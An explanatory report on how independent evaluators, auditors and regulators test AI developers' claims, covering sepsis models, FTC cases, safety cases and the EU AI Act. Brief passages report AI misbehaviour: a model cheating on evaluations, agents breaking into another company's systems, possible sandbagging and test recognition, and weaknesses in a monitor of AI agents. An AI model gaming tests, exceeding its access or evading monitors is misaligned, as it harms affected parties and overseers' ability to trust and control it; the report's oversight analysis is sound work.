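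| Every score, for sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Every score, for sepsis at any time in the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The results counted by visit support Epic's figure. Michigan fell just short of the claimed range, Oregon was within it, and the other two sites did better. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and in the last row three of the four sites fall below the range. Wong and colleagues cite an online meeting with Epic staff as their source for the range. The range has little meaning unless Epic also specifies how it counted.

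A hospital can't work out how many false alarms to expect from the AUC alone, even if the AUC is correct. The researchers set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that cut-off, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours.

The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

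The new version clearly outperformed the old one, which had a per-visit AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected the condition, such as an order for antibiotics. But every site had tuned the new version on local data, so the results may not apply to hospitals that don't.

The new version's alerts were also live during the study, while the old version ran silently. An alert could look correct only because it had prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

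### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Until June 2024 it advertised the tool as 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

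Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it with their test results. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The FTC alleges that Workado took its 98.3% from the students' results on academic text. On a mix of non-academic human and AI-written text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected 53.2% of the AI-written text.

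The FTC's press release, loosely summarising the agency's own complaint, compares the 98% claim with an accuracy of "just 53 percent" in independent testing. The fairer comparison is with 74.5%, which includes how often the model correctly recognised human writing, because 53.2% covers only AI-written text. If half of the test texts were human and both figures came from the same test, the model recognised about 96% of the human ones. The tests were independent of Workado, but the model's developers ran them.

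The FTC's case is still strong if its account of the documents is correct. The figure was for abstracts, but Workado applied it to marketing copy and to text from chatbots the students had not used in training. The worse results were already public, so discovering this required no new test.

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims about its detectors. The company must also keep records showing how it avoided overlap between training and test data, and why the test data suit the expected use. The FTC declined a request from two advocacy groups to require independent testing as well.

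Customers may still struggle to see the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, although one of its clauses still refers to it by name.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that screen people for concealed weapons, and over 800 American schools use them. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

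The FTC's announcement describes incidents at schools and gives no measured miss rate. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. One missed knife disproves a claim to detect *all* weapons, but it does not show how often the scanners miss them. After the stabbing, school officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

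That figure could mean that half of the people without weapons set off the scanner, in which case a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. It could also mean that half of the alarms were false, which would be a remarkably good result because hardly any students carry weapons. The first meaning is much more likely, but buyers should be told which one is meant.

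The alleged gap came from the system's settings and from Evolv's wording. A scanner may catch most weapons at one setting and ignore most laptops at another, but Evolv's customers needed it to do both at the same setting. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but said it would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

The complaint also concerned a test that Evolv advertised as validation by a fully independent third party. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegations that Evolv helped the testing organisation, a centre for safety at sports venues, design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

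Brundage and colleagues want auditors to let companies correct factual errors in a draft without influencing its conclusions. For example, a company could reasonably correct a scanner's model number, but not delete the finding that the scanner missed a weapon. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

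### Pieces' "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces sells software that uses a language model to summarize hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the model.

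In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found Pieces' figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it denied any wrongdoing and believed it had stated its rate accurately. The Attorney General's office did not announce a corrected rate, so the case gives no independent result to compare with the company's claim.

The claim would have been hard to support even if it were true. By the rule of three, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, human reviewers would need 25,000 hours. An automated judge could work much faster, but at a rate this low, the result would depend heavily on how many severe errors the judge missed.

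The claim also depends on whether Pieces counted errors per summary or per statement. At 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54. If the rate was per statement and each summary had 20 statements, they would contain about 1,080, or one in every 5,000 summaries. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe. A wrong drug dose presumably does, but a wrong admission date might not.

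The settlement only partly addresses this problem. It requires Pieces either to explain what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. An explanation would help hospitals interpret the figure, but it wouldn't show whether the figure is correct.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases are not a random sample of developers' claims. Regulators choose cases they expect to win, and researchers have more to write about when a popular product disappoints. A hospital that confirms its vendor's figure has little reason to publish the result. Epic's second model is the clearest recent example of a claim that held up, but many readers will have heard only about the first model's failure.

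Other false claims may never be discovered. Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. The share of all claims that are false could therefore be higher or lower than the share among published cases.

To estimate how far developers' safety claims differ from independent results, researchers would have to choose a set of products before knowing how well they perform, test them all, and publish every result. Croce and Hein came close to this when they re-tested published defences against attack and found that nearly all performed worse than their inventors had reported. But such defences are a poor guide to other products, because researchers can keep inventing stronger attacks after a defence is published.

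### Why claims and results differ

A developer can report its own results accurately and still mislead the next customer. If Epic's three sites and a fourth hospital were all chosen at random from the same large group of hospitals, the fourth hospital's result would have only an even chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the other three. In the later study, only one of the four sites had a result within Epic's range when the researchers counted by visit.

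An ordinary confidence interval does not account for differences between hospitals, because it reflects the number of patients at a single site. The intervals for those four sites extended only about 0.01 either side of the result, but results differed by up to 0.10 between sites. Developers who want to make claims about new sites should report the results from each site they tested and how much they vary.

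The gap between a developer's claims and independent results grows when the developer reports only its best result. Suppose a product is right 80% of the time and its developer tests it on 100 cases at each of ten hospitals. Through luck alone, the best of the ten results will average about 86%. If the developer advertises only that result, the next customer will probably see lower accuracy, even if nobody altered any data. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every test the developer ran, including those it stopped early.

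The product may also have changed since it was tested. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations were using its second sepsis model and more than 100 were still using the first. A hospital that reads about the new model's better results needs to check which model it uses.

Developers can also choose a metric that suits them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria, rather than only checking the ones a company has selected. That makes sense, but an auditor checking the developer's figure also has to repeat the developer's measurement, because a different metric alone could make an accurate claim look false.

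Even with the same metric, a worse independent result doesn't always contradict the developer's claim. Suppose the invented X-ray vendor had advertised a miss rate of 2%. The hospitals found 12 misses in 400, or 3%, but software with a true rate of 2% would do at least that badly about 11% of the time. If the vendor had advertised 1%, the same result would be strong evidence against the claim, because software with a true rate of 1% would do that badly less than once in 1,000 tests.

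### Capability gains presented as safety progress

Developers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct figure. Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that companies could present general improvements in their models as progress on safety. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with that score.

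Scores on many safety benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, closely tracked models' general capability. A developer could therefore expect a better score on these tests simply by training a more capable model. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models looked less safe.

Suppose that existing models score 7 points higher on a safety benchmark for every 10 extra points of capability. If a new model gains 20 points of capability and 15 on the benchmark, its greater capability would account for 14 of the 15, leaving one point that might come from safety work. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on improvements that greater capability alone would not produce.

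But an improvement can be real whatever caused it. If a new model makes half as many dosing errors, patients are safer even if the developer did no safety research. The charge of safetywashing applies when the developer credits its safety work for the improvement, or suggests that other risks have fallen too. The correlation between capability and safety scores also doesn't prove that capability caused the better scores, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety.

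Some later results suggest that a developer's choices matter a great deal. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was far more vulnerable to hidden instructions than Claude Opus 5, although both were among the leading models. General capability alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Tests of how a model tends to behave raise a more serious concern, because newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. Greater capability could therefore improve a model's safety score without making users any safer. A developer that claims progress on such a test could compare the same model before and after safety training, which would help separate the effect of the training from that of greater capability.

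## Combining the evidence and judging its independence

The hospitals in the invented example now have re-read labels, a miss rate and response times, but they can't decide whether to use the X-ray system from any one of these results alone. To reach a conclusion, an assessor can write an assurance case, which breaks a top claim about safety into smaller claims and links each to its evidence. The assessor also writes down the doubts that would defeat each step if justified. Safety engineers call these defeaters.

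### An assurance case for the X-ray system

Suppose the hospitals' top claim is that the system is fit to prioritise adult chest X-rays at all their sites, on any machine and at any hour. For this claim to hold, the model must miss at most 5% of collapsed lungs on each kind of machine, and at least 90% of X-rays showing a collapsed lung must reach a radiologist in time.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it | Verdict |
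|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the test set gives a fair measure of the miss rate | Specialists re-read the labels, and the hospitals removed patients who were also in the training data | Many collapsed lungs remain among the images labelled clear | Holds |
| Model: it misses at most 5% on each kind of machine | 12 misses in 400, with an upper bound of 4.8% | The average hides a weak group: the model missed 5 of 60 on portable machines | Unproven for portable machines |
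| System: at least 90% of collapsed lungs reach a radiologist in time | 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 86% | Radiologists read too many alerts late, especially at night | False |
| Controls: the hospitals will notice changes that make the system worse | Monitoring limits, and contracts that require suppliers to give notice | Somebody upgrades a machine without telling the hospitals | Holds while staff keep up the checks |

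The top claim fails for two reasons. The hospitals don't yet know whether the model is good enough on portable machines, and a larger test could settle the question either way. Also, too few patients are seen in time, and testing more cases would probably just confirm this, so the hospitals have to change how staff respond to alerts.

Good results elsewhere can't make up for either problem, because the top claim is true only if every sub-claim is. A scorecard that averaged the four rows might give the system a respectable mark despite both problems. Small doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of four sub-claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

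The hospitals can still make a narrower claim, that the model misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs on fixed machines. It missed 7 of 340 there, which gives an upper bound of about 3.8%. They should then stop relying on its flags for portable images, which the claim doesn't cover. The bound is a little optimistic because they dropped the portable machines after seeing a bad result, but even at 99% confidence it would be only about 4.6%, still below 5%.

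A daytime claim is harder to support. Radiologists read 95% of daytime alerts in time, so on fixed machines the system should handle about 92% of daytime cases properly (0.99 × 0.979 × 0.95). The hospitals can report this as an estimate, but to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the true share is at least 90%, they would have to follow about 1,300 such cases from the X-ray machine to the radiologist.

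### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Developers of general-purpose models have also begun to write assurance cases, usually called safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines one that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's top claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, to do this. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

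Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, under which there should be no credible doubts left that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view. Together they checked the scope and the logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against parts of the original case.

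Many of the reviewers' findings concerned the wording of the claim. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Google DeepMind also left unclear whether the "internal deployment" covered by the case meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, and whether the claim was about the model alone or the model with tools and memory.

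The reviewers also disputed the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after a software error. In both cases, one change got past ordinary controls even though nobody had tried to hide it. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could do such damage on purpose, but they undermine the assumption that ordinary oversight stops anything short of expert sabotage.

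Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did not show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. They also noted that the company had not ruled out sandbagging.

The review has its own limits. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or written it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Some documents they found missing may exist inside the company. They also praise the case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

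In one of their counter-cases, they argue that product tests alone cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm, and that the assessor also needs evidence about the developer's procedures and organisation. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed in 2025, covers the model as part of the whole system and its setting, and includes ethical questions such as privacy and equity alongside safety. For the X-ray software, this would mean asking which patients are affected by the misses as well as how many misses there are. If the software performed worse on images from portable machines, for example, the misses would affect some of the sickest people in the hospital.

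### Can a case rationalise a decision already made?

The main criticism of assurance cases is that a developer can decide to release a system and then assemble arguments for the decision. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may do so in good faith. Barrett and colleagues accept that confirmation bias and conflicts of interest can weaken a developer's own case. They add that writing a case does not ensure that anyone in the company understands the risks, especially if staff treat it as paperwork.

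Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to try to show that a system is *not* safe to deploy, an approach they take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They produced their counter-cases this way. This helps, but a reviewer determined to find fault can exaggerate minor gaps, so the developer needs a chance to respond. Barrett and colleagues let Google DeepMind comment on a draft.

However, even a good outside review may come too late to affect the release if the developer commissions it after fixing the release date. Four person-months is also far longer than the four business days SecureBio had to examine OpenAI's Astra model. A reader can ask which results would have stopped the release, and whether the developer wrote them down before testing. The invented hospitals can answer this for misses because they set the 5% limit in advance.

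### Grading the system and grading the audit

Readers who cannot work through a whole case may want a grade. Two recent schemes offer one, but they grade different things.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for grading both a system and the way its owner built it. Its rubric, called a maturity matrix, has four possible ratings and describes good practice at five stages of a system's life, from deciding its purpose to monitoring it in use. The assessor interviews people ranging from managers to users and affected communities, examines data and test results, and writes a report that recommends improvements.

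Kim and colleagues tried the scheme on two real systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that different organisations can use the scheme and that it finds problems specific to each system. But they were testing their own scheme, and the study could not show that systems with better ratings cause less harm. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether good procedures lead to good outcomes.

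They also use "third party" loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An assessment by a colleague from another department could therefore count as third-party, although it would be first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions.

Brundage and colleagues' proposed AI Assurance Levels grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider look at risks across the company. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for the most capable models generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors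 could rule out significant deception by the company.

The difference matters when a company advertises its grade. A level 2 audit could find that a system is dangerous, and a system could earn good maturity ratings from an assessor who believed whatever staff said in interviews. Ideally a reader would have both grades. The assurance levels seem more useful for judging a developer's claims, because they show how much of the evidence the auditor took on trust. But a high level would not be reassuring if the company had kept the main risk out of the audit's scope.

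### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can redact

Auditors who depend for income on the company they audit may hesitate to upset it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

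An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on developers for access. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens to use their models for free. A developer that disliked a report could refuse access the next time. METR also evaluates some released models without the developer's involvement, which avoids this pressure but limits what it can examine.

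Whoever chooses the scope of an assessment can determine its outcome without changing any results. If the X-ray vendor hired a laboratory to test only fixed machines, the laboratory could test them flawlessly and report 7 misses in 340. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and claims, add independence of method and supplement expertise. These purposes are useful, but an assessor who only confirms the developer's claims will not look for risks the developer left out.

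Redaction can mislead in the same way. Suppose the laboratory tested all the machines, but the vendor used its right to remove confidential details to strike out the portable result. Everything in the published report would be true, including that the software missed 12 of 400 and passed. If the laboratory could add that the vendor had removed a result affecting one kind of machine, buyers would at least know to ask about it.

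METR's own reports show how much these terms vary. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covered four developers, states that, unless otherwise noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before it was published in June. METR still reported a record amount of cheating. But a company's communications staff have an interest in how a finding reads, and they aren't needed to check for trade secrets.

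### METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI

A review published in October 2026 gave outsiders much deeper access but allowed them to say less about redactions. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

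METR and Redwood found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Some secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed account of a weakness can help someone exploit it. Companies also worry that evaluators will take confidential information to competitors. But neither concern requires hiding that a redaction affects the conclusion.

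OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they said they had not verified this. Their review is therefore outside evidence that the weaknesses existed, but not that they were fixed. The review also covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system while the researchers were there, so readers cannot use the findings to judge the current version.

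Outside experts also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes a separate investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would not have helped much unless somebody had time to read the extra material.

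### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work inside OpenAI as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the arrangement also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

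| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
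| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's publication terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are better than those of the METR and Redwood review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

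The rule on conversations with employees is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule could keep rumours out of a report, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

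Critics object mainly to the scope. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who can speak only to approved staff may not reach the person who knows about a problem.

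Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams, and that METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed in October. These critics are not neutral either, since Korbak lost his job at OpenAI and Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing the company for copyright infringement. But the published terms confirm much of what they say about restricted access.

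OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which an independent audit needs.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. That seems fair. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and it does look more like help with OpenAI's research than an independent check. The other three can produce useful evidence within their limits. For example, if METR found no serious misbehaviour in the selected training run, that would be useful evidence about that run but little evidence about OpenAI's other models.

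### Do developers act on what assessors find?

Even an independent report improves safety only if somebody acts on it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which looked for public evidence that developers act on such reports. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports dated between March 2023 and August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that, judged by developers' own safety frameworks, might indicate a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

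The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case led to binding action.

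The 86% figure is better read as the share of serious findings that the public can't connect to a fix, not the share that developers ignored. A company might have fixed a weakness without announcing it, announced the fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem, or already withdrawn the model. Casper is also not a neutral observer, since he has argued for years that auditors need deeper access, and other researchers might classify some findings differently. Even so, the public record would look reassuring only if the classification were badly wrong.

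A public response would not prove that the fix works, either. If the X-ray vendor told the hospitals that a new version had solved the problem with portable machines, the hospitals would still need to test it on new images from those machines. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up. Under such a procedure, METR and Redwood would have gone back to test OpenAI's fixes.

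## How regulators use the evidence

To sell its X-ray software in the European Union, the invented vendor will have to gather much of the evidence that the hospitals gathered for themselves, but an authority can keep the software off the market if the evidence is inadequate. Regulators' powers vary widely. European regulators will be able to ask for test data and sometimes the model itself, while American regulators more often investigate after something has gone wrong.

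### High-risk systems and their deadlines

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes two ways a system can fall into this class. The system may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under older EU laws, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants.

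Companies can't avoid the product rules by leaving safety out of their software's description. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this software counts as a safety component even if its maker mentions only efficiency, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

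In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements have not changed. The later date would apply to the X-ray software, because diagnostic software usually needs an outside assessment as a medical device. A program that ranks job applicants would have to comply eight months earlier.

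No provider has yet had to meet these requirements, so there is no record of how strictly authorities will apply them.

### What goes into the technical file

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes Articles 9 to 15 as the core of the Act's conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. The hospitals' work already covers many of these requirements.

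| Article | What the provider needs | Evidence in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A process for managing risks, including tests against limits set in advance | The list of hazards and the 5% limit on missed collapsed lungs |
| 10 | Relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible | Re-read labels and a count of images from each type of machine |
| 11 | A technical file with the contents listed in Annex IV | The claims, test plans and results |
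| 12 | Automatic logs | A record of when the software raised each alert |
| 13 | Instructions that help users interpret the output | The measured miss rate and a warning about portable machines |
| 14 | Effective human oversight | Radiologists who can overrule the software and have time to do so |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 12 misses in 400, and tests of the software on changed or manipulated images |

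Article 9 requires the provider to set the limits before testing, as the hospitals did, but the Act doesn't give the figures. The vendor could set its limit at 10% missed instead of 5%, and someone would have to judge whether that was appropriate for software that prioritises urgent patients.

Annex IV requires all test reports, dated and signed, along with descriptions of the data, the system's design and how people oversee it. A vendor that tested its software at ten hospitals could not legally include only the best result. The file must also give the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the provider intends to use the system. Patients too ill to leave their beds, who are X-rayed with portable machines, are one such group, though the vendor might argue that a type of machine is not a group of people. The software missed 8.3% of collapsed lungs on the portable images.

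### Self-assessment or a notified body

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. It checks its procedures and technical file against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. No outsider has to see the file before the system goes on sale.

The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which raises questions about the body's independence. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications. For regulated products, the assessment they already need also covers the AI Act's requirements. The notified body that examines the X-ray vendor's software as a medical device would therefore also check it against the AI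 Act.

A notified body can demand much more than the hospitals could. Annex VII gives it access to training and test data where relevant, and lets it ask for more evidence or tests. If it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it must run suitable tests itself. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have failed. In the invented example, it might require a test on 208 new images from portable machines, and could refuse a certificate if the results did not support the vendor's claim.

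National authorities can also investigate a system after it goes on sale, demand the technical file, and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. According to Mondaq, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a self-assessed system, such an investigation may be the first time anyone outside the company checks the evidence.

A provider may not have all the evidence. Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for the system's compliance, even if it cannot inspect the language model. The company can test how often the shortlist omits qualified people, but it depends on the model's developer for information about the training data.

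Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act into questions for providers. A company can use the questions to find missing evidence before it commits to a provider, but the provider doesn't have to answer them. The researchers left a quantitative evaluation of their method to future work.

### What the first harmonised standard covers

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the provider meets the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not.

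The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, the presumption covers Article 17, on quality management, but not Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The X-ray vendor could follow the standard and still need separate evidence that its software works properly after an image-processing upgrade.

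European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the other standards requested for high-risk systems were still in development. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The remaining standards may still be late. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, a European standard takes six years on average. At that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029, nine months after the second deadline. EN 18286 took a little over three years, so the average may be too pessimistic for these standards. The Commission has proposed cutting the average to four years and making standards developed under EU law free to read, but the European Parliament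 and the member states' governments have yet to agree.

Outsiders also have trouble following how these standards are written. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Openness matters because a limit in a standard could determine which products reach patients, and companies that sell those products often help write standards.

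### Can one standard define robustness?

The Act does not set robustness metrics or thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards alone cannot make up for this, because the right test depends on what must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

They illustrate the first point with two video systems. A filter that selects videos for children should let through very little harmful material, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A shoplifting detector might be allowed more false alerts if it catches most thefts. A fall in overall accuracy could therefore be tolerable in one system and serious in the other, depending on which errors increased.

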